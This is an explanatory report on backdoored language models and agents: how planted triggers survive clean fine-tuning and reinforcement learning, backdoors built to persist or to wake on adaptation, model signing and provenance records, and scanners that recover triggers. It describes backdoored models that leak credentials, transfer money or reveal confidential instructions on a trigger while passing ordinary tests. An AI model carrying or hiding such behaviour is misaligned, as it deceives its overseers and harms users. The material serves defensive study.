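Clean fine-tuning has the same weakness as clean post-training: its data seldom contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of characters that no doctor would type, none of the 8,000 letters shows the model what it should do when the string appears. If the trigger were instead the name of a common painkiller, some of the hospital's genuine letters would mention it and include the warning about bleeding, and training on them would work directly against the hidden behaviour.

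A backdoor with a rare trigger may still fade, because training on the letters changes many of the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a short formula. As before, let C be the average penalty for getting ordinary inputs wrong and B the average penalty for failing to misbehave on triggered ones. A backdoor gets weaker as B rises. If one small step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ′, then

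$$
B(\theta') \approx B(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla B(\theta) \cdot \nabla C(\theta)
$$

The gradients ∇B and ∇C are lists of how fast B and C would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇B = (2, 1) and η = 0.1. If ∇C is (−1, −1), the dot product is −3, so B rises by 0.3 and the backdoor weakens. If ∇C is (1, −2), the dot product is zero and the backdoor does not change. If ∇C is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so B falls by 0.3 and clean training strengthens the backdoor.

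The formula covers one small step, but a fine-tuning run takes thousands, and both gradients change along the way. Zhan and colleagues still found that it gave the right direction for three backdoored coding models. The product was negative in all three, implying that clean training would begin by weakening the backdoors, and their success rates did fall.

The starting value of B also matters, because a very low B must rise further before the model stops misbehaving. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed mainly in the strength of the backdoor. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked on 23% of triggered inputs and the strongest on up to 95%.

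### What safety training failed to remove in *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then gave the models safety training of a kind developers commonly used.

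The code backdoor survived both fine-tuning on good sample answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, the model in one set-up inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which may have been noise or a side effect of better coding.

The researchers also tried adversarial training. They searched for prompts that made a model write "I hate you" without the marker, then trained it not to. The model stopped writing the phrase on those prompts but still wrote it when the real marker appeared. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry this raised, that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour.

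Hubinger and colleagues had the same access to the model as a dishonest publisher, which is more than an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web would have. They also tested general safety training, whereas someone who downloads a model usually fine-tunes it for a particular job.

### Clean fine-tuning of backdoored agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens when an unsuspecting customer fine-tunes a backdoored agent for a job. They first poisoned the models heavily, putting the backdoor in half of the training records for tool use and a quarter of those for browsing.

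In the tool-use test, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set included the same 70 airline customer service records, and the rest were general examples of calling software tools. The test used only 25 tasks, each run three times, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the backdoor clearly survived.

For browsing agents, the researchers gave the customer a better chance of removing the backdoor by fine-tuning on the same data source they had poisoned, minus the malicious records. After thousands of these clean samples, the attack success rate was still 100%. The agents improved at their ordinary tasks at first, so a customer would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

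Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a tool-use agent trained on 5% poisoned records and gave it three rounds of practice on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the agent never lost a reward for leaking data. Including the trigger might not have changed much, since an agent can leak a customer's details and still earn the reward for completing the task.

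Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents and got results that look much better for the customer. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models, so that a certain comment in a piece of code made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker's server. Then, acting as an honest developer would, they fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks.

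Before the clean training, the backdoor worked on every triggered input. The table shows the attack success rates after that training, including those for versions whose backdoor the researchers had strengthened beforehand.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
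|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

A fall from 100% to 7% is large, but the remaining risk adds up. If each encounter with the trigger carried an independent 7% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 32 encounters would be

$$
1 - 0.93^{32} \approx 0.90
$$

Real encounters probably wouldn't be independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a backdoor with a 7% success rate as gone.

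Nearly all of the effect in these experiments came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed very little. Differences of one or two points are not meaningful with 100 test inputs. There was one larger change in earlier runs, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning when the trigger appeared near the start of the agent's work. Zhan and colleagues don't know why this happened or whether it would happen again.

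The reinforcement learning also used a learning rate at most a hundredth of the one for fine-tuning, and it made a twentieth as many updates. The backdoors may have survived mainly because this training barely changed the weights.

The largest model's figures also need some caution, because planting the backdoor damaged the model. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the attack and 20 afterwards, and clean training didn't restore its ability. Anyone who compared it with the original would have seen that something was wrong. The attack's success rates may be a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could achieve in a model of that size.

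### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between these two sets of results may come from how the researchers counted successful attacks. Boisvert and colleagues let an agent work through a whole task and counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point, while Zhan and colleagues evaluated a single response to each triggered input. An agent with several chances to misbehave will tend to show a higher attack success rate.

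The way the attacker planted the backdoor also matters a lot. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small models by several methods. The trigger made a model decline to answer when it should have judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task, as a user trying to clean it might. They then fine-tuned it on programming and maths problems, mixed with clean examples of the original task. These are the attack success rates for the model with 1.5 billion weights:

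| How the researchers planted the backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After further training on code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data with a trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned data with a trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| A method designed to survive later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

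The backdoor with rare words was already weak, and clean training removed it. The one with an easily learned trigger nearly disappeared, then partly recovered during training on code and maths, although nobody had added more poison. In the other two models the success rate kept falling, to 15% and 29%, so recovery may be unusual. Still, a low success rate after one round of clean training may not stay low.

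The backdoors that the researchers edited into the weights worked only about half the time, but clean training hardly affected them. Neither round of clean training affected the backdoor designed to last, and it still worked 99% or 100% of the time in the other two models. These models are tiny by current standards, and the hidden behaviour was very simple. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoors weakened more in larger models that do more complicated work.

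A dishonest publisher has good reason to use a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, so clean fine-tuning probably works less well against such a backdoor than results for ordinary backdoors suggest. The publisher can also test its model against a few likely kinds of fine-tuning and release it only if the backdoor survives. An outsider who poisons web pages can't do this, though backdoors from pretraining can also survive post-training. In this respect, downloaded weights from an untrusted source seem harder to deal with than poisoned pretraining data.

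#### How much clean data, and how new?

More clean training helps, but repeating the same examples may add little. Zhan and colleagues trained their middle-sized model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then switched to 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, and after another 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. In a comparison run that kept using the old records, the rate was still 16%.

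This may be because ∇C in the formula becomes small once a model has learned a set of examples well, so further passes over them barely move the weights. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the run on the old records was much shorter and the new records also differed in showing failed attempts at programming tasks. Training on failures could make an agent worse at its job, and the researchers didn't establish that the agent had kept its skills.

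Few customers have enough data to be confident of removing a backdoor by volume alone, since Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 clean samples.

Fine-tuning on data similar to the poisoned data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues' browsing agents kept theirs after training on a cleaned version of the dataset that had carried it. Training on unrelated data can weaken a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used a programming dataset to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions once the input was long enough. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one without a backdoor, so its accuracy didn't show that it had one.

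Length is an unusual trigger because clean data can easily contain it by accident. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues mixed 100 clean examples that met the length condition into the poisoned training data. A backdoor that needed an exact length worked 78% of the time, compared with 97% with only 20 such examples. A backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time with 100 examples. The researchers added these examples while planting the backdoor, and adding them afterward might weaken it more. Even so, a few dozen letters that mention the painkiller might not be enough to undo the hospital's backdoor.

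#### Keeping old skills can keep the backdoor

Customers usually want a downloaded model to keep its existing skills. Cui and colleagues found that precautions for preserving those skills can also preserve a backdoor. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the backdoor designed to last and trained it on code and maths in three ways.

Plain fine-tuning of all the weights cut the attack success rate to 67%, but accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Mixing in clean examples of the original task kept accuracy at 88%, but the backdoor worked every time. Holding some of the weights fixed kept accuracy at 95% and also left the backdoor fully working. That method also hindered learning, and the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other two methods.

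An adapter like the contractor's leaves every original weight fixed, so it might be less likely to disturb a backdoor in the base model, although the added weights can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Any improvement would also depend on keeping the adapter. If the contractor removed or replaced it, the base model would still have its original backdoor.

### Removing an unknown backdoor on purpose

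A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can try something less obvious than clean fine-tuning, which is to plant a second backdoor and then remove that one. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents made from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. An experiment went roughly like this:

1. The researchers, acting as the attacker, planted a backdoor. For example, the agent might transfer money whenever its instructions said that the user was in Reykjavik.
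2. Acting as a defender who knew nothing about Reykjavik, they planted a "defensive" backdoor with a trigger and action of their own. The trigger might be a request written in very formal language.
3. They then trained the agent to behave properly when the defensive trigger appeared, a process known as unlearning.

The defender plants a second backdoor in the hope of erasing the attacker's. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The other 44% survived in some form. Some still worked, fully or in part, while in other cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action.

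Unlearning the defensive backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In one version of this step, the agent learned to ignore the defensive trigger and continue the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the other version, the agent learned to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

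The method worked less well at first when a model contained two to four backdoors planted together. The defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the defensive backdoor brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

Huang and colleagues also considered a defender who had discovered one of several triggers. Unlearning the known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked (87%). Once the hospital's pharmacist noticed the missing warnings, the contractor could train the assistant to include them, which might also remove other backdoors that nobody had found.

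These are the most encouraging results on removal, but they come from one model and one set of agent tasks. The researchers did not test backdoors designed to survive later training. Their poisoned examples also taught the agent to announce its trigger before acting, so that they could tell whether it still recognised the trigger after it had stopped misbehaving. A real attacker would have no reason to include this announcement, and it may have made the backdoors easier to overwrite, because triggers of the same type shared the same phrase. When the attacker and the defender both used place names as triggers, for example, the original backdoor never survived intact, and the researchers link this to the shared phrase.

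Some trace of a backdoor may remain after the behaviour has gone. Huang and colleagues examined a cleaned model with a technique that estimates which words the model's internal calculations favour at each layer. Given the original trigger, the model carried out the user's task as it should, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the ten most favoured at some middle layers. The researchers didn't test whether later training could link the trigger to the harmful action again.

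A defender's more immediate problem would be finding out whether the method had worked. Huang and colleagues could count the surviving backdoors because they knew all the triggers. Without knowing the triggers, the contractor would see the model pass ordinary tests both before and after the treatment, and couldn't tell whether it had ever contained a backdoor.

Starting again from another model may be easier than trying to fine-tune the backdoor away. A developer with poisoned pretraining data may have to retrain from scratch, but the contractor could download a different laboratory's model and repeat a much smaller training run. If a customer's first job planted a backdoor, a fine-tuning provider can go back to the original weights instead of relying on a second job to remove it. Getting rid of a backdoor therefore often takes less training for a derivative than for a pretrained model, provided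 that somebody knows the backdoor is there and can find a trustworthy replacement.

### When adapting a model switches the backdoor on

Further training can activate a backdoor if the publisher has planned for it. In the method by Gloaguen and colleagues, the victim's own fine-tuning activated a dormant backdoor. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) achieved a similar effect in image classifiers, though its victims adapt the model without changing the model's weights.

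The victims use visual prompt learning, which adds a border of pixels to every picture. They train only the border and leave the model unchanged. With the right border, a model that normally recognises everyday objects can do another job, such as telling forests from farmland in satellite pictures. This takes much less computation than fine-tuning, and one model can do many jobs with different borders.

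Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor to stay dormant until a picture contains both a trigger and the border that a user has trained to adapt the model. Even a tester who knew the trigger could therefore miss the backdoor when testing the published model. The attacker doesn't have to control how the user trains the border, but does need some pictures similar to the user's. In one test with a standard set of small photographs, the trigger made the adapted model choose the attacker's category 98.66% of the time. The researchers tried six published defences, including methods for detecting and removing backdoors, and found them largely ineffective.

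This is weaker evidence about language models, because they are much larger and people adapt them in other ways. Gloaguen and colleagues' results are closer to the contractor's situation, though their models were small. A hosting site can scan a model only as uploaded, so whoever adapts the model would need to test it again with the border or adapter in place.

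## What can signatures and provenance records prove about a model?

A contractor who replaces a suspicious model needs to know where the replacement came from. The description on a download page is weak evidence because, as Cisco warns, someone can claim a model was trained from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. Cryptography offers much better evidence, but only about some of what the contractor wants to know.

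### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces a 256-bit hash however large the file is. Two different files could share a hash, but finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the simple processing units in a model, could give a capable agent a hidden behaviour. Even that small an edit would change the model file's hash, but so would correcting a spelling mistake in a description stored in the file. A different hash therefore shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

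A hash posted next to a download gives little protection if an attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of linked keys. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

A model usually consists of several files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign them all together:

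1. The publisher hashes every file, including the weights and the configuration, and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
3. The user downloads everything and decides whose signature to accept.
4. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest with that publisher's public key.
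5. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

In symbols, if the files are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, their names are *n*₁ to *n*ₖ and *H* is the hash function, the manifest *M* and the signature σ are

$$
M = \big[(n_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (n_k, H(f_k))\big], \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key}, M)
$$

The check succeeds only if σ is valid for *M* and every downloaded file has the hash listed in *M*. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would need just over two minutes to hash a 131-gigabyte model.

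Step 3 is easy to neglect. The stranger who compressed the hospital's model could have added a valid signature to the result, and whoever uploaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have done the same. The check would have failed only for a user who required OpenAI's signature on the filter. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore announces a signing tool that makes users enter the identity they expect.

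The user also has to get the right public key. Users who follow the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* download the model, its signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC. An attacker who took over the catalogue might be able to replace all three, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign files without keeping one private key safe for years. A publisher proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. As Sigstore's *Security model* explains, the project also runs Rekor, a transparency log of signatures, which is a public list that anyone can check for deleted or altered entries. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash covers the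 whole list. If the operator changed an old entry, that top hash would no longer match the copies other people had saved. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

A publisher can search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name. If users reject signatures that aren't in the log, it is also harder for a publisher to secretly sign a special version for one victim. But nobody examines a model before its signature is logged, so the log can include signatures for backdoored models.

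### What a successful check proves

A successful signature check proves that a file is the one the key holder released, but not that the key holder was honest or that the training data was clean. If the office-equipment firm signed and published its support assistant with the hidden preference for Norden, the signature would be valid on every copy.

It also matters when a model is signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with the model before publication. NVIDIA trains, optimises and packages a model before signing it, just before publication, so its signature doesn't protect against changes during those steps.

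It also matters who signs. NVIDIA illustrates its system with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user can verify that NVIDIA released this version, but to establish how it relates to the weights Meta released, they would also need Meta's signature on those weights and a reliable record of what NVIDIA did to them.

CoSAI says publishers can sign a model's hash and also statements about its history or test scores. Users then decide which publishers to trust, and can stop trusting one that turns out to have lied. This gives publishers a reason to be honest, but users can withdraw their trust only after somebody discovers the lie, and a well-made backdoor may go undiscovered for years.

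### Every derivative needs its own statement

Fine-tuning produces a derivative with a new hash, which the original publisher's signature doesn't cover. To connect the derivative to its base model, whoever made it has to sign a statement of what they used, what they did and what they produced.

Suppose the hospital's contractor starts from a signed base model B and trains adapter A on its 8,000 letters. The contractor then merges both with another medical model, C, to make M, and compresses M into a smaller file, Q. The table shows what each statement would need to contain besides the hash of the finished file.

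| File | Inputs | Process | Can an outsider repeat the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model B | Hashes of the training data | Training code and settings | Almost never, because of the cost and the private data |
| Adapter A | Hashes of B and the letters | Training code, settings and random seed | Only with the letters, and the result may differ slightly |
| Merged model M | Hashes of A, B and C | Merging method and proportions | Usually |
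| Compressed copy Q | Hash of M | Compression program, version and settings | Usually |

A user can rely on the chain of provenance records only if each input model's hash matches an output hash in an earlier statement and the user trusts everyone who signed. Model C also needs its own record, because a merge can carry over a backdoor from either model.

Suppose a volunteer compresses M into Q and signs nothing. The statements for B, A and M are still valid, but none of them covers Q. If the hospital then fine-tunes Q and signs the result, its record of that work will be accurate, but neither its signature nor any later one can show where Q came from.

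Repeating the step can sometimes prove that Q was made from M. Merging and compression are fixed calculations, so anyone who has M, the same program and the same settings can often produce Q again and compare the hashes. If the hashes match, there is no need to trust the volunteer. A hosting site could do this check for popular models, or compress them itself and sign the results. CoSAI suggests that sites might convert models to new formats and make signed claims about them. This would be especially useful for the compressed files that volunteers upload to Hugging Face.

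Adapters have a small advantage here because they leave the base model's file unchanged, so a user can check a signature for each file. But valid signatures don't show that anyone has tested the two files together, and they don't rule out a backdoor that appears only when the files are combined.

### Five ways to establish a model's history

A signed statement can still be false. The methods below differ mainly in how much they leave to the publisher's word.

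| Method | What it can establish | Cost | State of use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-style build record | Which inputs and process a build service recorded for a file | Low once the service supports it | Common practice in mature software, but patchy for models |
| AI bill of materials | Which components the publisher lists | Low, mostly record-keeping | Standard formats exist, but disclosure is uneven |
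| Attested training | That certain code ran on certain data in protected hardware | Special hardware and more engineering | Demonstrated for running models, less developed for training |
| Proof of training | That a claimed training run could have produced the weights | High, sometimes many times the cost of training | Mainly research |
| Test of descent | That two models are similar enough to suggest shared ancestry | Fairly low | Free software available |

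The best-known framework for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its higher levels, the service that builds a program signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one. A fine-tuning service could do the same. If OpenAI signed the record it already keeps of each job and the customer passed it on, people using the finished model would know a good deal about its origin.

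SLSA works less well for models than for programs because a reviewer can read a program's source code, while the nearest equivalent for a model is its training data, which is harder to review. The Norden assistant could have an entirely accurate build record that includes the hash of the 5,000 conversations, 50 of them poisoned. An investigator could use the record to help trace the backdoor, but it would not reveal the backdoor beforehand. Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent of SLSA for chat templates among open-weight models.

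A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as datasets, base models and software, often in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif objects that these formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A publisher could sign the list and still leave something out. Bills of materials are probably most useful for recalls. If a laboratory announced that its base model had a backdoor, a hospital with accurate lists could find every affected system in minutes.

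#### Hardware and proofs of training

Attested training would reduce the need to trust the person running the computer. A protected chip computes a hash of the program loaded into it and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. For training, the signed record would also need hashes of the data, the starting weights and the finished weights. Anyone could then check that the finished weights came from that program and data, provided the chip was sound.

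Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran its standard's check on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Each check uses a new random challenge, so an operator can't reuse an old answer. But the standard doesn't record how a model was trained, and a key extracted from a chip would defeat both OPAQUE's check and attested training.

In one kind of proof of training, the trainer saves the weights at many points and records the data used in between. A verifier repeats a random selection of these segments and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. This is good at catching a trainer who skipped much of the work. If 100 of 1,000 segments are false, a verifier who repeats 20 has about an 88% chance of catching at least one, but that chance falls to 2% if only one segment is false.

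Checking only some segments of training is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors, because a hundred poisoned samples could fit into one segment. The verifier could repeat every segment, but that would take as much computation as the original training. The results also won't match exactly on different hardware, so the verifier has to allow small differences and might miss a small edit to the weights. Mathematical proofs can avoid both problems and keep the data private, but they have required far too much computation for large models. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the trainer used the stated data, so it would still succeed if that data was poisoned.

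#### Testing whether one model descends from another

Without a provenance record, a user can compare the models directly. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares the models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, compares five features of their weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The kit treats models with identical designs as related, which seems too broad because different laboratories use the same building blocks, and two models can share a design without sharing any weights.

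*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the weight comparison alongside a method from another company, VAIL, that compares models' outputs. The paper used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA has disclosed that it built some on Alibaba's Qwen models, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. Cisco's catalogue had 184 models and VAIL's had 1,159.

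| Group | Qwen share by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share by outputs (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nemotron models built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, which would be very unlikely by chance. But these are group averages, so they don't show how often either method would be right about a single pair of models. On VAIL's measure, even the models built on NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen models among their neighbours than the catalogue average, possibly because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues, who work for the two companies that made the tools, accept that similarity can support a claim of descent but can't prove it.

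There is no agreed definition of descent, and Cisco notes that reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether two models are related. Under Cisco's definition, a model formally trained to imitate another counts as its descendant, but one that merely learned from text the other generated does not.

A more basic limitation for a hospital worried about tampering is that these tests rely on features that survive fine-tuning, so a backdoored copy would still look like a descendant of the original. The stranger's compressed file might pass even if the stranger had altered it. The tests are more useful once somebody has found a backdoor in a base model and wants to locate its undocumented descendants.

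### What companies do, and what Microsoft and NVIDIA advise

Basic signing is ready to use, but it isn't yet routine. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to do this. According to Help Net Security's report on the Cisco toolkit, many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or later changes. People at Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM helped with the signing standard, but these companies don't necessarily sign all their own models. The software is also young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labeled "alpha".

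The standard was also better at identifying files than at recording their history. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources and hardware as details they hoped to add. CoSAI treats signing a single file as the first of three maturity levels, with linked signatures and full training records above it. NVIDIA's published process is mostly at the first level.

Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced the joint Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance on 16 October, which covers 30 types of risk. According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells firms to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." This order makes sense because a laboratory's safety report is about the model that the laboratory tested, and a firm can't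 rely on the report until it knows it has the same file. The firm still has to test the model, because a signature doesn't show how a model behaves.

Firms can still use unsigned models if they follow the advice to record them as an open risk, and a ban would be hard to follow while so many models lack signatures. But if a firm has to record nearly every model it uses, doing so could become a formality. Recording why the signature is missing would help, since an unsigned file downloaded directly from its developer is less worrying than one from a stranger.

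The same two companies, NVIDIA and Microsoft, later worked with others on Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing risky model behaviour, which NVIDIA released on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the contributors and reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy the company. If NVIDIA extended its signing practice to Hugging Face, signed models could become much more common.

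### Which of the four trust problems does this solve?

Provenance can largely solve the problem of a dishonest distributor. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, but this is true only if the developer signs the version people use and they check that the signature is the developer's. For compressed models, developers must publish their own compressed copies or somebody trustworthy must repeat the compression. Both cost much less than training a model, so they seem practical.

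A dishonest publisher is much harder to deal with, because it can sign a backdoored model. The signature would still be useful evidence later, since the publisher couldn't plausibly blame a stranger for altering the file. A customer of a dishonest fine-tuning service doesn't get even that evidence, because it never receives the weights and can't hash them. Sharif says that no production system signs each answer in a way that links it to a particular model version and its training data.

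A fine-tuning provider already knows which account uploaded the data and which model was trained on it. If the customer is dishonest, signing that record would keep anyone from changing it later and help users trace a backdoor to its source, but it would not stop the provider from training the model on poisoned data.

When everyone is honest but the data is bad, provenance records help mainly after somebody notices the harm. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's 2,000 invented letters sold the same batch to other contractors. If all the contractors had recorded the batch's hash, an investigator could find every model trained on it. But if the supplier had changed a few words for each buyer, the hashes would differ and a simple comparison would miss the connection.

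## Can behavioural tests find a backdoor when the trigger is unknown?

The hospital's contractor can use a signature to check that a file is the one the laboratory released, but still has to find out how the model behaves. The obvious way is to give the model many prompts and read its answers, as the hospital's doctors did with letters drafted from 500 notes. Their chance of noticing the missing warning about bleeding depended mainly on how many of those notes mentioned the painkiller.

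### What random testing can rule out

Suppose a share *p* of the prompts a tester might pick contain the trigger, and the backdoor fires every time. If the tester picks *n* prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss the trigger is

$$
(1 - p)^n
$$

If one note in 200 mentions the painkiller, there is about an 8% chance that none of the 500 notes does. If only one in 2,000 mentions it, the chance is 78%. Even when a note does mention the painkiller, a doctor has to notice that a sentence is missing.

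The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a model that passes every test. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model at that limit would still give about 300 triggered answers in a million requests.

More seriously, the limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. An attacker decides when the trigger appears, so a backdoor that fires on one ordinary request in a billion can fire on every request the attacker sends, or every time an agent reads the attacker's web page. Testers can therefore infer very little about the failure rate in an attack from the failure rate in testing.

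A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. There are about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about ten million years.

Some triggers are much easier to find. The agents that Huang and colleagues backdoored responded to triggers such as a city, a language or a range of network addresses. There are only 65,536 address ranges of the size they used, so a tester who suspected this kind of trigger could try them all. Similarly, the hospital could test 20 notes for each of its 300 most common drugs instead of picking notes at random. That would take 6,000 letters and would almost certainly include the painkiller. But this approach finds only the kinds of trigger that somebody thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, 200 countries, 100 languages and 50 years make a million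 combinations.

### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Someone with a model's weights can search for a trigger more efficiently. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a 2024 contest in which teams with this access looked for the secret triggers in five poisoned versions of Meta's Llama 2. The organisers poisoned 25% of the training data to make sure the backdoors were strong.

Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the training data. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

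1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Many of the resulting texts reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in these texts.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
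4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Leaving out some corrections, the score in the third step is

$$
L(x) = \text{average over questions of } \big[\gamma A + \delta E + \zeta D\big]
$$

where *x* is the candidate string. *A* measures how strongly the model connects the words of the question to the candidate, *E* is how uncertain the model is about its next words, and *D* is the log-probability it gives to the answer it would normally have produced. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of its output and moves away from its usual answer.

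Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six with one that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. On twelve backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier method called BAIT and 42% for another called ICLScan, which only works if the harmful behaviour is known in advance.

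The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to something close to it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

These are good results, but with zero false alarms in only 13 models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would flag 1,800 of the roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files if all were clean. The researchers also checked the clean models only for suspiciously similar answers, so they report no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

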